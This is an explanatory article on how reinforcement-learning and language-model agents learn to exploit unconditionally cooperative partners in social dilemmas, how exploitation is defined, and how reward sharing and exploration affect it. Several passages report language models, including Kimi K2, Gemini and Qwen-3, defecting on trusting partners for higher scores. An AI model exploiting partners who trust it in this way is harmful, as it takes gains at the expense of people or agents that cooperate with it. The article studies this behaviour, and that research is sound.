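# How reinforcement-learning agents learn to exploit cooperative partners in social dilemmas, and how exploitation is detected

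## The prisoner's dilemma and the learning agent

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting, or taking something for itself at the other's expense, but everyone does worse if everyone defects. Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number as its reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. In a social dilemma, that reward also depends on what the other player does. An agent trained only on its own reward can therefore learn to defect against a cooperative partner, because this earns more reward than cooperating in return.

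Researchers have mostly studied exploitation in small artificial games, where they can count every payoff. It has become a more practical concern as companies deploy language-model agents, which increasingly encounter other people's agents. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) give the example of automated crawlers that competed to download training data from small code-hosting websites and accidentally knocked some offline. They also point out that rational agents will exploit an agent that cooperates unconditionally.

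Why does a learner come to exploit a cooperative partner when nobody told it to? And how can an observer detect the exploitation, given that an agent may also get a high score without it?

### A single round

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker later named it and added the story of two prisoners in separate cells who must each decide whether to testify against the other. In the game, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). If both cooperate, each gets R, the reward. If both defect, each gets P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. The standard values are T=5, R=3, P=1 and S=0. Each cell of the table below lists the agent's payoff first and its partner's second.

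| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) calls these values canonical. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used them for a tournament between learning algorithms.

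If the partner cooperates, the agent gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the partner defects, the agent gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. The agent therefore gets more by defecting, whatever its partner does. The partner faces the same rewards, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

This reasoning requires only that T > R > P > S. The sizes of the gaps don't matter in a single round, so raising T to 500 would change nothing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* treats the payoffs as a ranking. Sizes begin to matter when players add up payoffs over many rounds, so the repeated game adds the condition that 2R > T + S (here, 6 > 5). Without it, two players could take turns cheating each other and do better than two who always cooperated. With the standard payoffs, taking turns earns each player an average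 of 2.5 a round, compared with 3 for always cooperating.

The payoffs in this table give an agent two separate motives to defect. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) calls them greed (T is above R, so defecting on a cooperator beats cooperating with it) and fear (P is above S, so defecting protects against a defector). The paper uses "social dilemma" for games with either motive. In Stag Hunt, for instance, mutual cooperation pays 4 and defecting on a cooperator pays only 3, so fear is the only reason to defect, and an agent with a reliably cooperative partner gains nothing by defecting. The prisoner's dilemma has both motives, and greed is the one that puts a cooperative partner at risk.

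### Many rounds

When the game is repeated, each player can respond to the other's earlier moves. Defecting still earns the extra 2 points in the current round, but it may also change how the partner plays in later rounds, so a move's effect on the total score depends on the partner.

Cooperation also depends on the game having no known end. If both players know which round is the last, nobody can punish a defection in it, so both defect. Cooperating in the second-to-last round then brings no later reward, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists therefore usually leave the end open, for example by giving the game a small chance of stopping after each round.

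Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments for computer programs that played the repeated game. The simplest entry, Anatol Rapoport's tit-for-tat, won both. Axelrod concluded in *How to Promote Cooperation* that cooperation based on reciprocity can emerge and last if "the shadow of the future" is long enough, meaning that the players give enough weight to later rounds.

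Tit-for-tat is one of four partners that appear throughout the literature. The table shows what happens when an agent defects against each one in the first round and then cooperates for the next four.

| Partner | Its rule | Agent's payoffs | Agent's total | Partner's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate whatever happens | 5, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 17 | 12 |
| Always defect | Defect whatever happens | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 21 |
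| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move | 5, 0, 3, 3, 3 | 14 | 14 |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect for good | 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5 | 20 |

Steady cooperation would have earned the agent 15 with any of these partners except the one that always defects. A single act of cheating therefore gains 2 points against the unconditional cooperator, loses 1 against tit-for-tat, and loses 10 against grim trigger. (Once it has set off grim trigger, the agent would do better to go on defecting. That brings its total to 9, still well short of 15.)

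Always cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger behave identically until somebody defects. An agent that has never defected cannot tell which of the three it is playing, and can only find out by defecting. Doing so greatly reduces its total reward against grim trigger but increases it against an unconditional cooperator.

### How an agent learns

A reinforcement-learning agent begins with no knowledge of any of this. It has a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the policy can be just five probabilities of cooperating, one for each situation, or state, that Lee and colleagues distinguish: the opening round and the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both fit this format. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the opening round and whenever the other player has just cooperated. Grim trigger cooperates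 only in the opening round and after mutual cooperation.

After each round the agent receives a reward, here its own payoff from the table. It tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of present and future rewards, with later ones counting for less. A reward one round away is multiplied by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, and a reward two rounds away by γ². With γ at 0.9, a payoff of 3 in every round forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.9), or 30, while a payoff of 1 forever is worth 10. With γ at 0 the agent maximises only its payoff in the present round, so the repeated game reduces to the single-round game. One can also read γ as the chance that the game continues after each round, so an agent with a low γ resembles a player who doubts there will be another round.

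Finally, the agent has to explore, because it can learn an action's reward only by taking it. A common method is to usually choose the action that looks best and otherwise choose one at random. Leibo and colleagues started their agents with entirely random moves and gradually lowered the random share to one in ten. In a social dilemma, unlike in a maze or a game of solitaire, some of those random moves are defections, and they are how an agent first learns what its partner will tolerate.

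There are two main ways to turn this experience into a better policy. Q-learning keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each move the agent corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there, and α is a step size between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, minus the current estimate. Suppose the agent's estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation is 20. Both players cooperate again, so the agent receives 3 and returns to the same state, where the highest estimate is also 20. With γ at 0.9, the reward plus the discounted value is 3 + 18 = 21. The error is therefore 1, and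 with α at 0.1 the estimate rises to 20.1. If both players keep cooperating, and cooperation remains the higher-valued action, the estimate gradually approaches 30, the figure calculated above. In games with too many states to list, a neural network replaces the table of estimates.

Policy-gradient methods skip the estimates of individual actions and adjust the policy directly. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, and θ for the numbers inside the policy that training can change. The update is

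change in θ ∝ (G − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

where G is the return that followed the action and b is a baseline, roughly the return the agent would ordinarily expect. The gradient term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to move θ to make the action more likely. If the return beat the baseline, the action becomes more probable, and if it fell short, less. Take an agent that cooperates half the time, with a single adjustable number that sets the log-odds of cooperating. It cooperates, and a return of 30 follows where the baseline was 25. With a step size of 0.01, its probability of cooperating goes from 50% to about 50.6%. Learning consists of a great many nudges like this one. Piche and colleagues trained language models with updates of the same family.

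Neither formula includes the partner's payoff, so the partner's losses affect the agent only if the partner responds to them. The formulas also don't model the partner as a player with its own aims. Leibo and colleagues describe their agents as regarding each other as part of the environment, and Lee and colleagues use the term "naive learner" for an agent that computes its update as though the other player's policy were fixed. This assumption is true of the four partners in the table, whose rules never change, but not of a partner that is also learning.

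### When there is no button for defecting

In the prisoner's dilemma, one of the two actions is defined as defection, but most situations that people would call dilemmas have no action defined that way. Leibo and colleagues built their 2017 paper around this difference, writing that "cooperativeness is a property that applies to policies, not elementary actions."

In Gathering, one of the games Leibo and colleagues studied, two players walk around a map collecting apples for 1 point each, and either can fire a beam. Two hits remove the other player from the game for a while. Hitting someone earns no points, but the remaining player gets all the apples in the meantime. Defection here is a policy, such as firing whenever the rival comes near, rather than a single shot, which may miss or do no harm. The researchers sort policies into cooperative and defecting by some measure of conduct, for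 example how often a player fires. They call a game of this kind a sequential social dilemma if it has cooperative and defecting policies whose long-run payoffs satisfy the same inequalities as R, P, T and S in the one-shot game.

The best-known example is Coins. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) uses a version in which two players of different colours move around a five-by-five board, where coins in the two colours appear from time to time. A player collects a coin by moving over it and gets 1 point, whatever the coin's colour. If the coin is in the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The game has a small chance of ending at every step, set so that it lasts 500 steps on average.

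Taking one's own coin adds 1 point to the joint total, and taking the other player's coin subtracts 1. The joint total is therefore highest when both players leave each other's coins alone, but each always has an incentive to take them.

With some simplification, the game reduces to a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the two colours are equally common, every coin is collected, and two players who go for the same coin each get there first half the time. If both take only their own colour, each earns an average of 0.5 per coin that appears. If both take everything, the gains and penalties cancel and each earns 0. If one takes everything while the other sticks to its own colour, the first gets all of its own coins and half of its partner's, earning 0.75 per coin, while the partner averages −0.25. So T=0.75, R=0.5, P=0 and S=−0.25, which satisfies T>R>P>S and puts 2R comfortably above T+S. Altmann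 and colleagues do a similar calculation and get 1.5 for T and −0.5 for S, but these figures cover a pair of coins, while their R and P cover one. The difference matters a little, because on the mixed figures T+S exactly equals 2R and Coins would fail the second condition.

The game is still widely used, under several names and in versions whose scores aren't directly comparable. Lee and colleagues use a three-by-three board whose edges wrap around, with two coins out at once and only 16 steps per episode. *VS-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for models that read images as well as text, has a five-by-five version. The rewards of 1 and −2 are the same in all these versions.

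Coins also makes reciprocity harder than it is in the matrix game. Tit-for-tat needs only the other player's last move, but the board in Coins does not show who took which coins. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that an agent that sees only the current picture and has no memory cannot sustain cooperation, because it cannot reward or punish past behaviour. An outside observer also cannot tell from one pickup whether a player that takes a coin of the wrong colour is stealing it or taking the shortest path to one of its own.

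## What counts as exploiting a cooperative partner

Since a single move can mislead an observer, a definition of exploitation has to rest on what both players earn over the whole game. Lerer and Peysakhovich build the idea into their definition of a social dilemma: if one player commits to always cooperating, the other can earn more "at their expense". To make that phrase precise, say that an agent exploits its partner when:

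1. the agent earns more than some baseline;
2. the partner earns less than it would have if both had cooperated; and
3. the agent's gain depends on the partner's cooperation, so it would disappear if the partner always defected.

### The choice of baseline

Under a strong definition of exploitation, the agent must earn more than R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, while under a weak one it only has to earn more than P, the payoff for mutual defection.

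The strong version is easy to apply in the prisoner's dilemma, because an agent that meets the first condition also meets the other two. The players' payoffs in a round total 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one defects and 2 if both defect. If an agent averages more than 3, its partner must therefore average less than 3. The agent also needs its partner to cooperate in some rounds, since T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, is the only payoff above 3.

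But the strong version misses some cases. Suppose the partner cooperates at random in 40% of rounds and the agent always defects. The agent averages 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6, which is less than R. The partner averages 0.6, less than the 1 it would have earned by always defecting too. The agent is clearly profiting from its partner's cooperation, but this counts as exploitation only under the weak version.

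The weak version also gives an odd result when two players take turns defecting on each other. Each averages 2.5, which is above P and below R, and each relies on the other's cooperation, so each counts as exploiting the other. Anyone using the weak version should therefore also check whether one player came out ahead.

| Agent | Partner | Agent's average | Partner's average | Exploitation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
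| Always defects | Always cooperates | 5 | 0 | Strong |
| Defects every other round | Always cooperates | 4 | 1.5 | Strong |
| Always defects | Cooperates at random, 50% | 3 | 0.5 | Weak only |
| Always defects | Cooperates at random, 40% | 2.6 | 0.6 | Weak only |
| Takes turns defecting | Takes turns defecting | 2.5 | 2.5 | Weak only, both ways |
| Always defects | Always defects | 1 | 1 | None |

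The partner's loss must also be measured against a baseline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes harmful exploitation between people, which leaves the victim worse off than before, from mutually beneficial exploitation, which leaves both sides better off but on unfair terms. If the baseline is mutual defection, an agent that always defects on an unconditional cooperator harms it, because the cooperator gets 0 instead of 1. If the agent defects only every other round, its partner averages 1.5 per round, which is more than under mutual defection but only half of what it would get from mutual cooperation. The second condition compares the partner's payoff with R, so the definition covers both kinds of exploitation.

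### What exploitation is not

In reinforcement learning, "exploitation" usually means choosing the action that currently looks best instead of exploring others. An agent that keeps cooperating with a grim-trigger partner because cooperation has the higher estimated value is exploiting in this sense, and its partner loses nothing. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) uses the word both in this sense and for any round in which an agent defects on a cooperator.

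In game theory, a policy's exploitability is how much a best-responding adversary could gain against it. A policy can be highly exploitable without ever being exploited, as when two unconditional cooperators play each other.

Mutual defection leaves the partner below R, but the agent gains nothing from it. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, write that mutual defection "leaves no one to exploit". Always defecting therefore exploits some partners but not others, so exploitation depends on the partner as well as the policy.

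Punishment is harder to separate from exploitation. When tit-for-tat answers a defection, it often defects on a player who has already gone back to cooperating, and collects 5 points that round. In the five-round example above, though, tit-for-tat ended with 14 points, one fewer than steady cooperation would have earned, so it did not profit over R. Grim trigger ended with 20, while the agent that had defected once got 5. By the strong version, grim trigger exploited that agent, even though the agent defected first, because the conditions do not depend on who started. Whether the provocation justified the response is a separate judgement about blame.

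In groups, a player can free-ride. In the standard public goods game, players choose how much to contribute to a shared pot, which is multiplied and divided equally among them (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025, *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*). *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with five players, 10 points each and a multiplier of 1.6. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 16 points. If one player keeps its 10 points, it ends with 22.8 and the others with 12.8, which is still more than the 10 they would have if nobody contributed. If a second player also keeps its points, the three contributors end with 9.6 each, less than if nobody had contributed.

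Free riding has the same structure as exploiting a single partner, except that the loss falls on the whole group. If a contributor punishes the free rider by no longer contributing, it also hurts everyone else. In a two-player game, the partner can direct its response at the exploiting agent alone.

Finally, an agent can earn more because it is better at the game. Suppose two players of Coins leave each other's coins alone, but one moves faster and collects twice as many of its own. The slower player earns less, but it earns as much as a player of its ability would under mutual cooperation, so the second condition fails. In *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Fujimoto and Kaneko (2019) rule out differences in skill by giving two simulated players the same payoffs and the same way of learning. Some pairs still settled into a pattern where one cooperated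 more than the other and earned less.

### Hard cases

If an agent defects once against tit-for-tat, Anastassacos and colleagues would label that round exploitation. But defecting in the first round lowers the agent's five-round total by a point, so it isn't exploitation under the strong version. If the agent waits until the last round to defect, tit-for-tat has no chance to respond. The agent then finishes with 17 points to its partner's 12, which is exploitation under the strong version too.

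If the partner moves at random, cooperating with probability *q*, an agent that always defects averages 1 + 4*q* and the partner averages 1 − *q*. The agent averages more than R only if *q* is above one half. When *q* is one half, the agent averages exactly 3, which counts as exploitation under the weak version but not the strong one.

Defecting against the coin-tosser is also self-protection, since an agent that cooperated would average 1.5 while the coin-tosser averaged 4. Calling play against random partners "exploitative" can therefore mislead. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Meta's Llama 3 as exploitative unless its opponent always cooperates. That description is based on experiments in *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024), in which opponents cooperated at random with varying probabilities. When that probability is low, there is little cooperation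 to exploit. And a model that cooperates with the one partner that always cooperates is passing up the largest gain available.

**Division of labour with unequal rewards.** Suppose two agents can cooperate by taking one job each, one worth 4 points and the other worth 2, and each gets 1 point if they don't cooperate. Whether the agent with the 4-point job is exploiting its partner depends on whether they can swap jobs. If they can, taking turns would give each an average of 3 points, and an agent that refused to swap would be keeping its partner below that. If only one of them can do the 4-point job, 2 points is all the other can get from cooperating.

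The definition can't be applied until somebody decides which split counts as mutual cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich treat this as a coordination problem on top of the cooperation problem, and say that the right split will often depend on context. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, quote a business strategy maxim that makes the same distinction: "cooperate to grow the pie, compete to split the pie". An agent can bargain hard over the split, even unfairly, without defecting.

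### Is it a fault to exploit a program?

An agent that always defects against a program that always cooperates meets all three conditions by the widest margin the payoffs allow. Researchers disagree about whether this behavior should count in the agent's favor or against it.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues score defection as the "optimal action" against a program that always cooperates. In one of their thirty-round games, a language model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23, earning 136 points to the program's 21. Their scoring counts the seven cooperative rounds as errors. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) likewise treats the way Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents as part of its evidence for strategic intelligence.

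*Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (Ong, Lye and colleagues, 2025) measures the same behaviour with a "Troublemaking Rate". Backmann and colleagues in effect take a point off a model's morality score each time it defects. They also compute a payoff score, which rates the model's payoff in each round on a scale from the worst to the best it could have got given its partner's move. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is always best by that measure, so the two scores must add up to 100%. Alibaba's Qwen-3 averaged 100% for payoff and 0% for morality when the researchers presented the games without a moral context.

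One reason to call this competence is that a fixed program has no interests, and nobody receives the points recorded for it. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) describes its fixed opponents as "controlled stimulus conditions", meaning that they give every model the same treatment. Experimenters may also have asked for a high score, as Payne and Alloui-Cros did in their prompt. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, acknowledge that defecting can be optimal for a player that knows its partner will always cooperate. A model that keeps cooperating may also have failed to work out what it is playing. In some early rounds of Tirapongprasert and colleagues' study, the model cooperated because it had misidentified the program.

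Critics of this view point out that the same policy will later be used with partners who do have interests. A simple learner responds to moves and payoffs, so it treats a script and a trusting person identically if they make the same moves. A language model could tell them apart, but experimenters don't always give it the information to do so. Backmann and colleagues' privacy scenario introduces the scripted partner as Kate, who runs a competing company, and gives the model no explicit goal. A model that defects there can't be excused on the grounds that it was following instructions or knew that nobody would lose.

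Defenders of the competence view have a good answer, which is that most real partners respond to how they are treated. An agent that always plays its best response will cooperate with tit-for-tat and grim trigger, because cheating them costs too much. Training it to be kind to a script may also make it easier to cheat. Ong and colleagues altered a model's internal activations to make it more agreeable. It stopped defecting on the cooperative program, but its median rate of cooperating with a program that always defected rose from 0 to 0.44. (Steering it towards conscientiousness or openness also brought the defections down to zero, with a smaller rise, so the price depends on the method.)

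This answer protects only partners who can retaliate. Some can't, because they have no record of earlier rounds or nobody else to deal with. The program that always cooperates represents these partners. The answer also assumes that the agent recognises a reciprocator. The model that Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested was wrong about its partner in almost half of the rounds against tit-for-tat. After reasoning, it gave cooperation, the optimal action, an average probability of only 35%.

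The critics have the stronger argument when the agent can't know that its partner is a script. But they are predicting how the agent will treat other partners, and a score against a script can't confirm that. A fairer test would show an agent the same moves twice, telling it once that a person receives the partner's points and once that nobody does. An agent that defects only when nobody loses is playing competently against scripts, but one that defects in both cases has a fault, however high its score. A simple learner can't be told who receives the points, so the responsibility falls on whoever trains it against scripts and then deploys it with people.

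### Why the definition leaves out intention

None of the three conditions depends on the agent's intent. The simplest learners have no intent towards the partner, because the partner's payoff does not enter into their updates. If a Q-learning agent defects on a cooperator because its estimates favour defecting, the partner still gets 0.

Exploitation can happen by accident. An agent that chooses one move in ten at random and otherwise cooperates will defect in about 5% of rounds. Against an unconditional cooperator, it averages 3.1 per round and its partner averages 2.85. This barely satisfies the strong version, which is a reason to consider the size of the gain as well as whether there is one.

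Leaving out intention also separates describing exploitation from judging it morally. The philosopher Allen Wood argues in *Exploitation* (1995) that exploiting someone means using them by taking advantage of a vulnerability, and that this is not wrong by definition.

Considering an agent's intentions would mainly help observers predict exploitation. Xie and colleagues describe a ten-round prisoner's dilemma between two language models, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, both of which knew when the game would end. Kimi cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth. Another model rated how self-interested Kimi's stated reasons for its moves were, and the score rose from 34 out of 100 in the first three rounds to 63 in the next six and 94 in the last. The stated reasons had therefore begun to change well before the final round, while Kimi was still cooperating.

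Xie and colleagues warn that these stated reasons may not reflect the computation that produced the move, so they are weaker evidence of intention than they seem. If the definition of exploitation required intention, every finding of exploitation would depend on the hardest thing to measure. An agent that gave friendly reasons, or none, would also not count as exploiting its partner, even if the partner lost just as many points.

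## Learning to defect against a partner that always cooperates

An unconditional cooperator is the easiest partner to exploit, because it plays the same way after a defection as before. The argument that a learner will come to exploit it needs four premises:

1. The agent maximises only its own return.
2. The partner cooperates whatever the agent does.
3. In every round, defecting on a cooperator pays more than cooperating with it.
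4. The agent tries defection often enough to learn this.

If all four premises are true, the agent learns to defect. But each premise can fail, and several methods keep learners cooperative by making one of them false.

### Why both kinds of learner end up defecting

Consider a Q-learning agent with a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a step size of 0.1. Because its partner always cooperates, the agent can use the same two estimates in every round, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Suppose both estimates are 30, the return from cooperating forever.

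The agent now tries defection once. It receives 5, and the next round is worth 30 as before, so the target for its estimate of defecting is 5 + 0.9 × 30 = 32. The agent moves that estimate a tenth of the way toward the target, from 30 to 30.2. The estimate for cooperating is still 30, so a single trial has made defection the preferred move.

If the agent keeps defecting, its estimate climbs towards 50, the return from defecting for ever. Cooperating once and then going back to defection is worth 3 + 0.9 × 50 = 48. The long-run advantage of defecting now is therefore 2, and it would be 2 with any discount factor:

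(T + γV) − (R + γV) = T − R = 2

Here V is the value of the next round. The partner will cooperate in that round whether the agent cooperates or defects now, so γV is the same on both sides and cancels out. A patient agent therefore gains exactly as much by defecting against this partner as one that ignores the future, although game theorists usually rely on patience to sustain cooperation.

A policy-gradient agent gets to the same place by a different route. Let p be its probability of cooperating, which it controls through the log-odds, or logit. Its expected payoff in a round is pR + (1 − p)T. Raising the logit raises p at the rate p(1 − p), so the gradient on the logit is

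p(1 − p)(R − T) = −2p(1 − p)

This gradient is negative for every p strictly between 0 and 1, so updates make cooperation less likely on average, though individual updates vary by chance. Counting later rounds multiplies the gradient by 1/(1 − γ), which doesn't change its sign.

*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) proves a similar result for a population of policy-gradient learners. Each agent in the model cooperates with a probability that does not depend on its partner's past moves, so no agent retaliates. The average dynamics lead the population to pure defection whether agents keep their partners or change them every round.

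### A cooperative partner meets PPO

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*. One agent chose its moves by adding an estimate of the other player's return to its own, and it had no way to punish. Its partner learned by PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can shift the policy. The pair trained ten times on each of three games. The rewards below are averages over the last five episodes.

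| Game | Reward if both cooperate | Best reply to a full cooperator | PPO agent | Cooperative agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (T=4, R=3, P=1, S=0) | 3 | 4 | 3.7 ± 0.3 | 0.7 ± 0.8 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 4 | 3.8 ± 0.3 | 2.9 ± 1.7 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 10 | 11 | 8.5 ± 0.2 | 4.9 ± 0.3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the PPO agent earned more than it would have under mutual cooperation and the cooperative agent earned far less, which is exploitation under the strong definition. Two PPO agents playing each other earned only 2 between them, so the PPO agent's gain came from its partner's cooperation. If the cooperative agent cooperated in every round, the averages imply that the PPO agent defected in about three quarters of them.

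The stag hunt works as a control because defecting against a cooperator lowers the defector's own reward. An agent that forages while its partner hunts gets 3 instead of 4, and the partner gets −1. The PPO agent's average of 3.8 is what it would get by foraging in one round out of five, which would reduce the hunter's average to 3, close to the 2.9 in the table. These defections lower both players' rewards, so they look more like incomplete learning than exploitation. The wide margin on the cooperative agent's reward also suggests that some runs went much worse than others.

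In the traveller's dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers match, both players receive that amount. If they differ, the player with the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other receives the lower number minus 2. The best reply to 10 is 9, which pays 11. The two rewards always add up to twice the lower number, so the combined reward of 13.4 means the lower number averaged about 6.7. The PPO agent undercut a generous partner much further than was profitable. It took most of the combined reward but still earned less than the 10 it would have received if both had named 10.

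A fourth game, CleanUp-Lite, gave a milder result. Two agents pick apples, which grow only if somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns no reward. PPO picked about 100 apples when it played with the cooperative agent, compared with 40 when it played with a copy of itself. It cleaned about as much in both cases, and the pair's joint reward was higher with the cooperative agent (18, compared with 14). Morri and colleagues think coordination matters more than exploitation in this game. The figures are only suggestive, because there were only five runs and the margins of error were wide.

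### Giving the agent a stake in the partner's payoff

The most direct way to stop the exploitation is to change what the agent maximises. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) do this in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* by letting each agent keep a share s of its reward and divide the rest equally among the others. With two players and the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs, an agent that cooperates with a cooperator receives 3s + 3(1 − s) = 3. If it defects, it keeps 5s and receives nothing from its partner, who earned nothing. The agent therefore gains more by defecting only if s is above 0.6, so each agent must give away at least 40% of its reward to make cooperating at least as good as defecting.

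Larger groups can need more reward sharing. Willis and colleagues trained seven PPO agents on their own rewards, then gradually lowered s, the share of its own reward each agent keeps, until the group did as well as it could. This happened at about 0.29 in Commons Harvest, where a patch of apples never grows back once it is picked bare, and at 0.25 in a seven-player version of Clean Up. In both games, the initially selfish agents had to give away more than two thirds of their rewards.

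A share that works for one set of payoffs can fail for another. If T rises from 5 to 5.9, the agent can keep at most 51% of its reward, so an agent that keeps 60% will go back to defecting. Altmann and colleagues designed DRIVE for this problem. Its agents exchange the differences between their rewards, so the incentive grows and shrinks with the payoffs. But the partner has to take part in the exchange, and a stranger's agent may not.

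Valuing the partner's payoff also doesn't guarantee a fair result, because an agent that adds up payoffs has little reason to care how they are distributed. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained five agents in Clean Up to value the others' average outcome as well as their own. The group collected 1,530 apples, more than under any other reward they tried, but its poorest member got none. The two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples and hardly cleaned. If an equal split is the cooperative baseline, the eaters were exploiting the cleaners, even though all five agents had benevolent rewards.

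Mohamed and colleagues got a much more even result by penalising agents for earning more or less than the others. The agents couldn't see one another's rewards, so each estimated them from what it would have earned in the others' place. Every agent then took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning, and the total fell by only about 12%.

### How much exploration is enough

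In the Q-learning example, one defection was enough because the two estimates started equal. If the agent instead values cooperation at 30 and defection at 0, and each trial of defection has a target of 32, its estimate for defection after n trials is 32(1 − 0.9ⁿ). This passes 30 on the 27th trial. If one move in ten is random, and half of those are defections, reaching that trial takes about 540 rounds. If one move in a hundred is random, it takes about 5,400. Exploring less therefore delays the switch to defection, but only an agent that never explores would cooperate indefinitely.

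Some agents learn to defect much faster. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) describes agents trained against a wide range of randomly generated partners. When these agents later played against a fixed strategy, they identified it and settled on the best response within a single episode. Against a partner that always cooperates, the best response is to defect.

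Making the agent explore more doesn't produce cooperation with this partner either. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, study learners that receive a bonus for keeping their choices random. Write z for the log-odds of defecting, D for the estimated advantage of defecting, and η for the strength of the bonus. Their equation is

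dz/dt = D − ηz

Against an unconditional cooperator, D is always 2, so z settles at 2/η. The agent defects 88% of the time when η is 1 and 62% of the time when η is 4. More exploration never pushes the defection rate below 50%, because randomness can weaken a preference for defection without reversing it.

The outcome is different if defection reduces later rewards. In one of Geng and colleagues' games, any defection ruins the environment, and neither player earns anything until it recovers. It has a 5% chance of recovering each round. With little exploration, agents that began with a strong preference for defection never lost it. With a moderate amount, every pair that started with some chance of making either move ended up mostly cooperating. With too much, randomness undermined cooperation as well. Anastassacos and colleagues saw a similar pattern when agents could choose their partners.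 Agents that explored too little never reached cooperation, and those that explored too much cooperated less in the end.

In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) placed 900 agents on a grid, all choosing their moves with the same neural network. Across 30 runs, cooperation was high when the agents explored little and collapsed as exploration increased. One possible interpretation is that the agents cooperated only until they discovered defection.

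Weng and Lee argue instead that the shared network loses the ability to tell the two moves apart. As exploration increased, its estimates for cooperating and defecting converged until they were almost equal. When they added the current level of exploration and the stage of training to the network's inputs, cooperation held up. This supports their explanation, since the extra inputs don't hide the higher payoff for defecting. Their agents also never face a fixed partner, because whatever one of them learns changes all the others. The study is therefore better evidence of a problem with shared networks than of agents cooperating because they don't know that defecting pays more.

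### Starting out cooperative

An agent may start out strongly inclined to cooperate, for example because it first learned by imitating cooperative players. How long this inclination lasts depends heavily on the learning rule. The policy gradient above contains the factor p(1 − p), which is tiny when p is close to 1, because an agent that hardly ever defects has few chances to learn from defecting. If agents follow the average gradient, one that starts at 99% cooperation takes about eight times as long to fall to 50% as one that starts at 90%, and one that starts at 99.9% takes about 76 times as long as the one that starts at 90%.

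Geng and colleagues' learners stop cooperating much faster. After every interaction, they adjust both actions by their estimated values, even if they rarely choose one of them, so without the exploration bonus z rises at a constant rate of 2 per unit of time. An agent that starts out cooperating 99.9% of the time therefore takes only about three times as long to learn to defect as one that starts at 90%.

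A Q-learner's disposition to cooperate is only a set of initial value estimates. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025) gives one learner a 90% chance of cooperating by setting its initial values to 1.1 for cooperation and −1.1 for defection. The learner then updates these values as it would any others.

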